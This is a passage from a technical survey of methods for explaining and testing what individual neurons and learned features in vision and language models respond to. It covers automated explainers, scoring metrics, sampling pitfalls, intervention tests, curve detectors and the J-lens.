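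Rott Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA did worse when it lacked either the top images or the ability to generate new ones. They also report that it needs human supervision, because it is prone to confirmation bias and draws conclusions from small samples. As a partial remedy, the agent can ask a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which has no record of the earlier experiments, to describe the images. The image tools can also fail, so if a neuron doesn't respond to an added bow tie, someone should check that the bow tie is in the picture. *AnyBottle* (2026), which still uses MAIA to name visual concepts, allows it 25 rounds of experiments per concept, which makes it impractical for thousands of units.

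Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, use a fixed sequence of steps for vision neurons instead of an open-ended agent:

1. They keep only neurons with a clear preference, whose 99th-percentile activation is at least about ten times the median.
2. They crop the top 20 images to the region that activates the neuron most, and group similar crops together.
3. For each group, they choose the two best-matching concepts from a predefined list.
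4. They generate new images of each concept and count how many activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the original images did.

The images that most activated one neuron suggested that it responds to either small round beards or a curly, dense coat. Its activation passed the threshold on 26% of the images generated for beards and 98% of those generated for coats, so the beard hypothesis was probably wrong.

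Across one network, 86% of the generated images passed, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. But Ji and colleagues calculated the 86% after discarding hypotheses that scored below the average. Without this step, their method scores 73%, so nearly half of the improvement comes from discarding those hypotheses. Discarding them is sensible, but it leaves the firings that prompted them unexplained. The test also checks only whether a neuron fires on images that fit the hypothesis, not whether it stays silent on others, so a neuron that fires on every dog would pass easily as a detector of curly coats.

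NeuronScope breaks up descriptions that combine several ideas. One language model writes broad descriptions from the top examples, and another splits them into single conditions, each of which could be false. The system groups similar conditions and picks one from each group. It then rewrites each chosen condition for up to five rounds, keeping versions that predict the activations better. In Liu and colleagues' tests on three language models, the rewriting raised the average correlation by about 0.05 to 0.10.

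Their worked example, neuron 8893 in the fifth layer of Llama, shows how much can go wrong. Three broad descriptions became 16 conditions and finally six explanations. Two of the 16 conditions concerned words such as "calculate", but none of the final six explanations mentions calculation. Three of the six are about the hash sign or the start of a comment in computer code, so they hardly count as separate meanings. One explanation refers to oddly placed double curly brackets, which are almost certainly the marks that the researchers put around firing tokens to show them to the explainer. The original examples are worth reading even when an automated description scores well.

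Scores can also exaggerate the benefit of revision. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that one of their agent's revised descriptions beat the first attempt for 64% to 83% of units, depending on which language model the agent used. But the agent made up to four revisions. If all five descriptions were equally good, one of the four revised ones would score highest 80% of the time by chance. Individual cases such as the French one are better evidence that revision helps.

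### From "words about travel" to a testable hypothesis

Suppose a neuron in a language model has top examples such as "she flew to Lisbon" and "our train to Kyoto", and an explainer describes it as firing on "words about travel". This description doesn't specify which token the neuron fires on, so almost any strong firing in a travel article would seem to confirm it. The wider sample shows that the neuron fires on "to" but not on "suitcase" or "passport".

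In a model that predicts the next token, later words can't influence the activation on an earlier one, so a hypothesis has to refer to the token itself and what comes before it. "Fires on 'to' before a place name" breaks this rule, because the neuron has no access to "Lisbon" when it fires on "to". Liu and colleagues include the rule in their explainer's instructions. It doesn't apply to BERT, which processes text in both directions. The following invented example fits the rule, for a neuron whose strongest activation is about 6.

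| Part | What the hypothesis states | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger token | The neuron fires on "to" | The strong firings in new text are mostly on words such as "flew" or "airport" |
| Context | A word for a journey comes within the previous ten tokens, with no destination after it yet | "To" fires just as strongly without a journey word, as in "I spoke to" |
| Pole | Positive, with both the gate sum and the other sum positive | Matching cases are mostly negative, or positive because both sums are negative |
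| Strength | Above 2 in at least 80% of matching cases | Clearly fewer than 80% of matching cases exceed 2 |
| Exclusions | Below 0.5 in at least 95% of cases with "flew from", "gave it to" or the second "to" in "flew to Lisbon to" | Clearly more than 5% of these cases exceed 0.5 |
| Coverage | At least 80% of the positive firings above 2 are of this kind | A random sample of such firings contains many of another kind |

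The exact numbers are a matter of judgement, but the researcher must choose them before looking at the new examples. Because the claims are about proportions, a single exception doesn't refute them. The researcher should also state which kinds of text the hypothesis covers, such as English web pages and chats. The negative pole needs a separate hypothesis.

Short sentences that differ in one respect are a quick first test. "She flew to" should activate the neuron strongly, and "she flew from" and "she spoke to" only weakly. If "she posted the parcel to" also produces a strong activation, the neuron may respond to movement towards a destination, not only to journeys by people. The researcher can revise the hypothesis, but the parcel example can't count as evidence for the new version. That needs fresh examples, such as "the ball rolled to", which should also activate the neuron if the new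 version is right.

### When "A or B" is a legitimate hypothesis

Some neurons may respond to two distinct concepts, and describing them with a single concept will be vague or wrong. To test MAIA on cases with known answers, Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 synthetic neurons, which are programs that detect specified concepts in images. Some respond to one concept, such as stripes. Others respond to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. Others respond to either of two concepts, such as trains or instruments, and the correct description of these has the form "A or B".

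With a trained neuron, the researcher has to rule out alternative explanations. A neuron that detects "dog or leash" should fire on either one alone, while a neuron that detects "dog, if there is a leash" should fire only when both are present. A neuron may also respond to a shared property. If it fires on trains and trumpets because both are shiny metal, it should also fire on a kettle but not on a wooden violin. If it detects trains or instruments, it should fire on the violin but not the kettle.

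For gated neurons, it is also worth checking whether A and B belong to the same pole. Choi and colleagues found a neuron whose most negative activations came on text about places on the US west coast, such as Portland and Puget Sound, and whose most positive ones came on phrases such as "east coast" and "eastern Sierra". "West or east" would be a misleading description because the two push the activation in opposite directions, so this neuron needs a separate hypothesis for each pole.

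If A and B do share a pole, each should have its own trigger, context, strength and exclusions, and each should predict firings on new inputs where the other is absent. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent reports a unit as polysemantic when two descriptions with different meanings have similar support. But two poor descriptions can also have similar support, so each has to predict well by itself, and together they should account for most of the firings. A researcher who keeps adding alternatives to cover the rest will end up with a list that could fit any neuron.

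## Testing a hypothesis against the neuron's firings

A hypothesis about a neuron predicts which tokens the neuron will fire on. To test it, a researcher applies the hypothesis to new text, records when the neuron fires and counts the errors. An error is either a predicted firing that didn't happen or a firing that wasn't predicted. A hypothesis can make very few errors of one kind and very many of the other, so the choice of metric matters.

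### Precision, recall and three combined metrics

Suppose someone proposes that a neuron fires on words for food and tests this on 1,000,000 tokens. The neuron fires on 1,000 of them (F), the food concept occurs on 5,000 (C), and both happen on 400 (B).

| Metric | Formula | Value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | B / C | 0.08 | Share of food words on which the neuron fires |
| Recall | B / F | 0.40 | Share of firings that are on food words |
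| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.13 | An average that stays low if either precision or recall is low |
| Intersection over union | B / (F + C − B) | 0.07 | Of the tokens with a firing, a food word or both, the share with both |
| Correlation | mean of (a − ā)(c − c̄) / (σ_a σ_c) | 0.18 | How closely the activation and the prediction rise and fall together |

In the last formula, a is the activation on a token and c is the prediction. The bars mark averages over all tokens, and the σ terms are standard deviations. The value of 0.18 comes from setting every firing to 1 and everything else to 0. With the real activations, strong firings would count for more.

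The precision of 0.08 suggests that the hypothesis is too broad. The neuron does not fire on 92% of food words, so it may fire only when the word meets a further condition, such as appearing in a recipe. With a recall of 0.40, the hypothesis does not explain 600 firings, and the researcher should read a random sample of these before changing the wording. F1 and intersection over union show that the hypothesis does poorly overall, but not whether the cause is low precision or low recall.

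The food hypothesis is far from explaining the neuron, but it does capture a real association. The neuron fires on 8% of food words, which is 80 times its rate of 0.1% across all tokens.

Yet the neuron fires on food words 400 times, so its 50 strongest firings may all be on food words. If the researcher counts only these 50 as firings, recall rises to 1 and precision falls to 50/5,000, or 0.01. The SoLU raters applied their 80% threshold to this kind of recall, so this neuron would have passed easily.

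Accuracy, the share of all tokens that the hypothesis gets right, is even more misleading. The food hypothesis is wrong on 5,200 of a million tokens, so its accuracy is 99.5%. The hypothesis that the neuron never fires would score higher, at 99.9%.

In these terms, the made-up hypothesis about "to" after a journey word required a precision of 0.8 in its line on strength and a recall of 0.8 in its line on coverage. It helps to check the definitions in other papers, because some researchers treat the neuron as a detector of the concept, which swaps precision and recall.

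### How the sample changes the numbers

Most researchers can't label a million tokens for every neuron, so they work with samples. The table shows what the same food hypothesis would score, on average, with each of four different samples.

| Sample | Precision | Recall | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 tokens | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 500 random firings and 500 random other tokens | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
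| 500 random food words and 500 random other tokens | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| The 50 strongest firings and 50 random tokens | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |

In the second row, firings make up half of the sample, although only one token in a thousand is really a firing. Food words on which the neuron stays silent are rare among the other tokens, so the sample includes only two or three and precision looks excellent. Recall is still right, because a random sample of firings contains food words in the true proportion. The third row has the opposite problem. Everything in the last row is wrong, because 50 random tokens will usually contain neither a firing nor a food word.

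One remedy is to weight each example by the number of tokens it stands for. In the second row, each of the other tokens stands for 1,998, and weighting brings the expected precision back to about 0.08. But the estimate then depends on two or three examples, and about one sample in ten would contain no such examples and give a precision of 1.

Drawing two separate samples is more reliable, one of random firings to measure recall and one of random tokens where the hypothesis predicts a firing to measure precision. With 200 tokens in each sample, the food neuron's recall estimate would typically be off by about 0.03 and its precision estimate by about 0.02. Precision and recall together determine F1 and intersection over union, which equals 1 / (1/precision + 1/recall − 1). But the researcher needs a word list, a language model that labels tokens, or some other way to find tokens that match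 the hypothesis in a large body of text.

### Explain, simulate, score

The first large set of automated scores came from samples much like the one in the last row. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to try to describe all 307,200 neurons in the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each.

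The procedure has three steps:

1. **Explain.** The researchers ran a large collection of text through GPT-2 XL and recorded each neuron's activations. According to Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, this was 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens, and GPT-4 saw the five with the strongest activations. It received them as a list of tokens, each followed by its activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and wrote a short description.
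2. **Simulate.** A second copy of GPT-4 received only the description and some new text, and predicted the activation on every token. Its prediction was an average of the numbers from 0 to 10, weighted by the probability it gave to each.
3. **Score.** The score was the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

Bills and colleagues also had a more demanding way to score. They put the simulated activations into GPT-2 in place of the real ones and measured how much its next-word predictions changed. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give the formula as

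ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the neuron's average activation)

A description scores 1 if replacing the neuron's real activations with ones simulated from the description leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and 0 if it does no better than replacing them with a constant. This took too much compute to run on every neuron, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation between simulated and real activations, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. They also checked that people preferred the descriptions with higher scores, in case the copy of GPT-4 writing the descriptions used wording that helped the copy simulating the neuron but meant little to a human reader.

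Most descriptions scored poorly, with an average of about 0.15, as Choi and colleagues report. Just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had a description that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI called most of these neurons "not very interesting". Scores were lower in later layers and fell steeply when the researchers applied the method to larger models. Descriptions written by people scored higher than GPT-4's. Lee and colleagues later repeated the procedure on random neurons, with GPT-4 as the explainer and the weaker GPT-3.5 as the simulator, and got an average of 0.12.

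A low score can mean that the neuron has no short description, that GPT-4 missed it, or that the simulator couldn't apply it. In an experiment that bears on this, Bills and colleagues started from random directions in the tenth layer and alternately rewrote the description and adjusted the direction to fit it better. The average score reached 0.72, compared with 0.15 for the layer's neurons, so GPT-4 could describe and simulate some directions well. But they had adjusted these directions to raise the score, so the result doesn't show that the network uses them.

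A description that is too broad can also score highly. Bills and colleagues calculated many of their scores on a mix of top examples and random text, because most random passages contain no firing. By OpenAI's own account, a score of 0.8 therefore means that the description covers most of the neuron's strongest behaviour. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a unit that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". If the description leaves out that condition, the simulator will predict a firing on every "stop" and still get a high correlation, because such samples contain few uses of "stop" without those words. Leo Gao, one of the original researchers, had found a "don't stop" neuron during the project and was the first to notice that the descriptions tended to be too broad. A separate paper, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), tested the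 best-scoring descriptions as plain predictions of when a neuron fires and found a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50.

OpenAI listed several limits of its method. Some neurons may be too complex for a short description, or may represent concepts that people have no words for. The descriptions cover what makes a neuron fire but not what effect its firing has. A neuron that fires on full stops might help the model predict a capital letter or count sentences, and the description would be the same in either case. Because the method finds correlations and not mechanisms, even a high-scoring description could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. The method also needed a lot of computing power.

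### What has improved since 2023

Researchers still follow the same three steps, but with better prompts, more candidate descriptions and much lower costs. Lee and colleagues found that the list of tokens and numbers was hard for a weaker explainer to read. They instead gave GPT-3.5 the plain excerpt followed by a list of the tokens on which the neuron fired most strongly. This prompt was less than half as long, and GPT-3.5's average score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. The change made no clear difference with GPT-4.

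Choi and colleagues' use of 25 candidate descriptions per neuron made a larger difference. The most common score was around 0.5 or higher in the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, whereas it had been close to zero in most layers of GPT-2 XL. In some layers the scores had two separate peaks, one for neurons with good descriptions and one for neurons with poor ones. Going from one candidate to a few raises the average score quickly, but after that the gains shrink along a predictable curve.

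Part of the rise from 0.15 comes from the scoring, since Choi and colleagues averaged only 0.38 without their specially trained simulator. The two projects also studied different models and texts. Still, Llama 3.1 8B is about five times the size of GPT-2 XL and its neurons scored higher, so size alone can't explain the steep fall in scores that Bills and colleagues saw in larger models.

Costs have fallen even faster. EleutherAI put the cost of explaining a large set of learned features at about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Its researchers also tried measuring precision and recall separately, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025) introduced five new ways to score a description. Choi and colleagues began to want a score based on precision after people started using their descriptions to steer a model, because those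 users need to know about related contexts in which a neuron does not fire.

### Two checks on the metrics themselves

With so many ways to score a description, it is useful to know which ones can be trusted. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, showed that 19 published methods that look very different have the same basic form. Each takes a list of a unit's activations and a list that says where the concept is present, and compares them with some metric. The methods differ in only four respects:

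- the metric
- the source of the concept labels, which may be people, a language model, an existing labelled dataset or the prompts used to generate new inputs
- the size of the pieces they compare, such as whole passages, single tokens or parts of an image
- the dataset, which should not overlap with the one used to write the description

Before comparing two published scores, it helps to check whether each description was tested on whole passages or single tokens. A description such as "words about travel" could do well on passages, since the neuron fires somewhere in most travel articles, but fail on single tokens.

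To compare the metrics, Oikarinen and colleagues begin with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires on the dogs and the cat, so the right description is "pet". "Animal" also gets a recall of 1, because every firing is on an animal, and "dog" also gets a precision of 1, because the neuron fires on every dog. Only "pet" gets an intersection over union of 1, while "dog" gets 0.67 and "animal" gets 0.5.

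They turned this into two checks that work on any metric. The missing-labels test takes the correct description of a unit and randomly deletes about half of its concept labels, to imitate a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random false labels until there are about twice as many, to imitate one that is too broad. A metric passes if its score falls noticeably for more than 90% of units in each test, both for real units from vision and language models and for idealised ones that match a concept exactly.

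The first two results columns below give the share of real units whose score fell. The last column comes from a separate experiment on units whose function is already known, such as the output neuron for an image class. It measures how consistently the metric ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones, where 1 is perfect.

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passes both tests | Known functions |
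|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | yes | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | yes | 0.87 |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 96% | 99% | yes | 0.84 |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | yes | 0.81 |
| Intersection over union | 94% | 100% | yes | 0.81 |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | no | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | no | 0.72 |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | no | 0.67 |
| Correlation on top and random examples | 88% | 60% | no | 0.66 |
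| Spearman correlation | 64% | 49% | no | 0.09 |

Two of the metrics that pass, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve, haven't been described yet. Cosine similarity is like correlation but doesn't subtract the averages first, so its value depends on a neuron's average activation, which Oikarinen and colleagues consider a drawback. The area under the precision–recall curve summarises precision and recall over every possible threshold, so the researcher doesn't have to choose one.

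Many of the failures happen because firings are rare. Suppose a neuron fires on one token in a thousand and a description matches it perfectly. Doubling the number of positive labels adds one false positive per thousand tokens, which lowers accuracy only from 1 to 0.999 but halves precision and intersection over union. For idealised units that fire on more than 10% of inputs, every metric except recall passes the extra-labels test. Spearman correlation, which compares rankings instead of values, performs poorly because in most of the inputs it ranks, the unit is inactive and the concept is absent.

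Correlation fails when the sample combines top-activating and random examples, but the same formula passes when the whole sample is random. The failure matters most for the older literature, because Bills and colleagues scored neurons this way. Methods that generate new inputs from a description have the opposite bias. The generator provides examples of the concept, but nobody has labelled the other inputs that also contain it, so these methods can only use metrics that favour narrow descriptions. For example, Ji and colleagues reported the share of generated images that activate a neuron, which is equivalent to precision.

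Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing the two checks is a minimum requirement. In the experiment with known functions, precision did almost as well as F1 despite failing a check, perhaps because few of the wrong descriptions there were narrower versions of the right one. The checks also don't determine how high a correlation must be before a neuron counts as explained.

Correlation on a random sample is the best metric in this comparison, but it is expensive if people provide the labels. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that labelling 50,000 images for one neuron and one description costs about $600. Its method reduces this to about $2.20 by sampling informative images more often, correcting for the uneven sampling with weights, and showing each neuron's 180 images to three raters. The resulting estimate is less accurate, with an expected error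 of 20 to 25% in the correlation.

### A model case: the Arabic-script feature

For some hypotheses, a simple program can do the labelling. Bricken and colleagues used one to test a learned feature that seemed to fire on text in Arabic script, including Persian and Urdu. Arabic characters occupy known ranges in Unicode, the standard numbering of the world's characters, so the researchers could check the hypothesis on 40 million tokens.

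They gave each piece of text s a score that compares how likely it is in Arabic-script text with how likely it is in the training data as a whole:

score(s) = log( P(s | Arabic) / P(s) ) = log( P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic) )

The second form follows from Bayes' rule. P(Arabic | s) is 1 if every character in s is Arabic and one in ten billion if any is not. Arabic script makes up about 0.13% of the training tokens, so an all-Arabic string scores about log(1/0.0013), or 6.6, and one containing a Latin letter scores about −16. Some tokens are fragments of a character and may belong to several scripts, so Bricken and colleagues sampled real occurrences of these and counted how often the fragment was part of an Arabic character. Because the feature's activation can depend on earlier tokens, they also tried strings of different lengths ending at the token and kept the highest score, counting the token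 as Arabic if that score was above zero.

They then tested two claims. The first, **specificity**, is that the text is usually Arabic when the feature is active. Arabic script accounts for 0.13% of all tokens but 81% of those on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5.

**Sensitivity** means that the feature is usually active when the text is Arabic. Here the feature did less well. In a handful of random examples, it failed to fire on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic "the". When a character is split into two tokens, it typically fires only on the second. Bricken and colleagues found that other features fire in exactly these places, one on "al-" and another on the first token of split characters. The hypothesis should therefore be narrower than "Arabic script", and the rules these exceptions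 follow could be added to it.

The correlation between the feature's activation and the Arabic label, which combines both results, was 0.74. Bricken and colleagues also looked for an equivalent neuron. Only one neuron had any Arabic in its top 20 examples, and only in one of them. The neuron whose activations were most similar to the feature's responded to a mixture of languages, of which Arabic was a small part.

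Three similar tests show that a low correlation can come from a faulty label. A feature for DNA sequences correlated at 0.80 with a program that looks for strings of the letters A, T, C and G. In nearly all the disagreements examined, the text was DNA written with spaces, which the program didn't allow for. The feature also fired on the mark 5'-, which introduces a DNA sequence but isn't part of one. A feature for base64 scored only 0.38, mostly because the program also accepted hexadecimal strings, which have a feature of their own. A feature for Hebrew scored 0.55, and part of the gap may come from a companion feature that covers the first halves of Hebrew characters. Reading the disagreements before rejecting a hypothesis is worthwhile, as long as the researcher tests any corrected label on new text.

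Bricken and colleagues put more effort into specificity because their main aim was to show that the feature wasn't polysemantic. If 98% of its strong firings are on Arabic script, a second meaning could account for only a few of them. A feature that misses some Arabic text can still have a single meaning. They also admit to choosing features that were easy to test. A feature for text about fantasy games would be harder to test, because no simple program recognises such text.

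### How far weak activations need explaining

Three quarters of the Arabic feature's weakest firings are on something other than Arabic script. One of the main disagreements about when a unit counts as explained is whether these mismatches matter.

Bricken and colleagues think that strong activations matter most, because a weak firing adds little to the model's calculation. This reasoning is nearly exact in their one-layer model, but they acknowledge that it depends on conjecture in deeper models. They also suggest that weak firings may come from the method, because a learned direction that is slightly off from the one the network uses will respond weakly to other things.

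This second reason doesn't apply to neurons. A sparse autoencoder only estimates its directions, but a neuron is part of the network, and everything it outputs goes into the residual stream. Its weak firings are therefore not measurement errors, though they may still be unwanted side effects of training.

One argument for explaining weak firings is that there are so many of them. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique of the follow-up to Bricken and colleagues' study, compares naming a feature after its top examples to calling water "the drowning liquid", a name that describes an extreme case and leaves out nearly everything else water does. The critique recommends that Anthropic label each band of examples with its share of the activations, such as 0.4%, so that readers can see how little of the feature's behaviour the name covers.

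There is also some direct evidence that moderate firings matter. Choi and colleagues found that the behaviour they wanted to understand sometimes depended on activations below the top range. Neurons that contributed heavily to a particular output were often firing far below full strength, so descriptions based on top examples might not fit. The "again" neuron's readable firings are also well below its strongest.

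Measurement can settle part of the disagreement. In their work on curve detectors, Cammarata and colleagues weighted each firing by its strength and asked what share of the total activation came from the proposed concept. For the Arabic feature, most of the total activation comes from Arabic script. The weakest firings are mostly on other text, but they add little to the total.

Food could account for most of the food neuron's total activation or only half of it, and the top examples would look the same in both cases. Suppose the 50 strongest firings, all on food words, have an average activation of 10. If the other 950 average 0.2, on food words and other words alike, food accounts for 570 of the total activation of 690, or 83%. The unexplained firings are then numerous but small. If the other 950 average 2, food accounts for 1,200 of 2,400, and half of what the neuron adds to the model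 has no explanation.

A researcher can therefore leave weak firings unexplained if they make up little of the neuron's total activation, but should state the cut-off and report recall and the share of total activation above and below it. Total activation is only a rough guide to importance, because a weak firing can change the model's answer when two next words are almost equally likely. A researcher who is labelling neurons so that others can search for them can accept a fairly high cut-off, but one who wants to show that a neuron never responds to a certain kind of text can't use any cut-off, since a single weak firing on such text would disprove the claim.

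## Testing by intervention and by reading the weights

A description can match a neuron's firings perfectly and still miss what the neuron does in the model, as with the neuron that fires on full stops. The description would score just as well if later layers ignored the neuron's output. To learn how the neuron affects the model, researchers need to intervene on its activation or read its weights.

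### Swapping activations between sentences

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Jing Huang and colleagues, tests GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, both against when the neurons fire and by intervention. Huang and colleagues first sampled 300 descriptions at random from the best ones, the roughly 1,700 that by their count scored at least 0.8.

In what the researchers call the observational mode, a description is a claim that the neuron's activation is above zero on every string that fits it and on no others. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large body of text for tokens on which the neuron did fire, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those tokens fit the description. More than 95% of the sentences were valid in a manual check.

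The precision of 0.64 and recall of 0.50 come from this test. The average F1 was 0.56, compared with zero when the researchers paired descriptions with random neurons. One neuron that supposedly responds to days of the week fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Recall is low partly because any positive activation, however faint, counted as a firing. The same rule raises precision, but over a third of the strings that fit a description produced no positive activation.

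Neurons not specifically related to a concept can also carry information about it. Huang and colleagues trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations, to recognise the strings that fit a description. The probe reached an F1 of 0.73 with 16 neurons whose descriptions matched the concept, and 0.69 with 16 random neurons.

The intervention mode tests whether the model uses the neuron to carry the concept. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should answer 2024. The researcher also runs the model on "The year after 2000 is", records the neuron's activation and copies that activation into the first run. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001. Huang and colleagues call this an interchange intervention, and their score is the share of sentence pairs in which the answer changes as predicted.

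Huang and colleagues built such tasks for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together cover about 80,000 of GPT-4's descriptions. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres and naming capitals. For each task, they swapped groups of neurons of increasing size, chosen by GPT-4's descriptions, at random, or by how well the activations separated fitting tokens from others. On most tasks, the neurons chosen by description did no better than random ones. They did better on numbers, but the neurons chosen by activation still did far better than those chosen by description. In the first layer, the best fifth of the neurons chosen by activation, over a thousand neurons, accounted for 80% of the effect. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer as predicted.

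This is a harsh test for single neurons. A neuron that fires equally on all years carries no information about which year it is, so copying its value from an input containing 2000 into one containing 2023 changes nothing, even if the model needs the neuron to detect that a year is present. The comparison between groups is harder to dismiss, although the method that chose neurons by their activations on the test inputs had an advantage. Choosing neurons to edit by GPT-4's descriptions usually worked about as well as choosing them at random.

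Newer descriptions do better on a different intervention. Tigges and colleagues replaced neurons' strong activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model, with activations simulated from a description. They estimated how much of the damage from ablation a simulation could undo, and the simulated activations undid 73% of that amount. But a description can pass this test even if it omits what the neuron's output does, because the model's own weights still supply the output vector.

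### Ruling out rivals to the curve detectors

The evidence is much stronger for ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, a vision network trained to classify photographs. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) argue in *Curve Detectors* that each one detects curves of a particular orientation. They expected the work to take a week, but it took months. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) give seven arguments for the claim, each of which counts against a different rival explanation, and suggest applying the same arguments to other features.

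Many of the photographs that most strongly activate 3b:379, one of the ten neurons, show clocks, so it might detect clocks rather than curves. To test this, the researchers generated images from scratch, adjusting them to raise the neuron's activation. The result was always a curve, even when they also optimized the images for variety. Everything in such an image is there because it made the neuron fire more, so curves themselves cause the firing. However, these images show only what activates the neuron most strongly.

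To test whether the neuron has a second meaning at lower activations, Cammarata labelled over 800 images by hand, drawn from across the range of activations, without seeing how strongly the neuron had fired on each. Strong firings were reliably on curves, and weaker ones were increasingly on curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Weighted by strength, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the firings, and the researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. By tracing which earlier neurons had caused the firings, they found faint curves that Cammarata had missed, partly because hours of looking at curves had given him afterimages. These results make a common second meaning unlikely, but a rare one could still exist within the 45% outside the two curve labels. The results also don't establish recall. Most of the images labelled as curves seemed to produce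 weak firings or none, and the researchers gave no precision–recall curve because they thought labelling errors would dominate it.

The researchers tested whether the neuron responds to colour, or to any shape at the right angle, rather than to curves. The dataset doesn't record the radius or orientation of its curves, so they drew their own. Some of these drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. Sharp angles produced weaker responses, which grew as the researchers rounded the corners. Barely visible changes in a curve could also move the activation by several standard deviations, so "fires on curves" is only approximately true.

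Drawings can mislead when they leave out what a neuron detects. A neuron in the next layer seemed to detect upward-facing curves, but it also had puzzling responses at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant.

The researchers took photographs that made one curve detector fire and rotated them step by step. The detector's activation rose and fell in a bell-shaped tuning curve around its preferred orientation, and as it stopped firing, the next detector started. If the ten neurons merely happened to respond to some curves, rotation should have no such orderly effect. Together the neurons cover almost the full circle of orientations, and neurons that respond to curves in two orientations help fill the gaps.

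Experiments with images can't rule out that a curve detector has another trigger nobody tested, but its weights can be checked for signs of one because they apply to every image. Each curve detector receives input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer through a small grid of weights. When the earlier and later detectors have similar preferred orientations, the positive weights lie along the shape of a curve, so the later neuron adds up small pieces of curve in the right places. When their preferred orientations are opposite, the weights are negative. This pattern rotates with the later neuron's preferred orientation. Olah and colleagues saw nothing in the weights that suggested another cause of firing, though there were many small weights they couldn't explain.

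The network probably uses the curve detectors, because neurons in the next layer that detect circles, spirals and curved surfaces take input from them, weighted in the expected way. Measuring how much the final classification depends on the curve detectors would require an ablation.

One way to test whether an explanation leaves out something essential is to rebuild the neurons from it. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built a small network with weights they chose by hand, using only what they had learned about how curve detection works. Its neurons responded to drawn curves much as the originals did, across a range of radii and orientations. A vague idea of what a neuron does wouldn't be enough to choose every weight. The match is approximate, though, and it doesn't show how the two networks would compare on photographs.

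Most neurons in language models are harder to treat this way. A curve detector is only a few layers from the pixels, whereas the input to a late MLP neuron comes from the residual stream, which contains contributions from every earlier layer. There is also no obvious equivalent of drawing a curve with a chosen radius for a neuron that responds to irony. It is often easier to start with the output vector, which is a single fixed list of numbers.

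### Reading an output vector with the J-lens

A language model chooses its next token by comparing the final state of the residual stream with the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The simplest way to read a neuron's w_out is to compare it with the same vectors and see which tokens score highest. This works well near the end of the model, but it doesn't account for anything later layers do with w_out.

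The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes the later layers into account. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it to find the concepts a model is poised to put into words. A Jacobian records how much each number in the final residual stream changes when someone slightly changes each number at an earlier layer. As *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) defines it, the J-lens uses an average:

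J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_layer(t)

Here h is the residual stream, and the average runs over many texts, over positions t and over all positions t′ from t onwards. It therefore includes effects on later tokens as well as the next one. Apart from a final rescaling, a token's score for a neuron is then

score(token) = u_token · (J w_out)

where u_token is that token's list in the unembedding matrix. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses scores of this kind to rank the whole vocabulary for any direction in the residual stream, and w_out is such a direction.

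A made-up residual stream with only two numbers shows the difference. The list for "Paul" is (1, 0), the list for "John" is (0, 1), and the neuron's w_out is (1, 0). Comparing w_out directly with each list gives "Paul" a score of 1 and "John" a score of 0. But if later layers keep both numbers and, on average, add three times the first to the second, then J w_out is (1, 3), which raises the score for "John" to 3 and leaves "Paul" at 1.

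For a gated neuron, the researcher has to read both ends of the token ranking for w_out, because the positive pole favours the tokens at the top and the negative pole those at the bottom. According to Shone and Dunlap, the gate of the "John" neuron (number 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B) is open only when its activation is negative, so the neuron adds −w_out. The tokens it favours are therefore at the bottom of the ranking, and someone who read only the top would miss them.

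The J-lens is an approximation, and some of its limits matter for neurons:

- **Depth.** It reads best after the first third of the network and before the final layers, as *U-Space* (2026) notes, so the reading of an early neuron deserves less trust.
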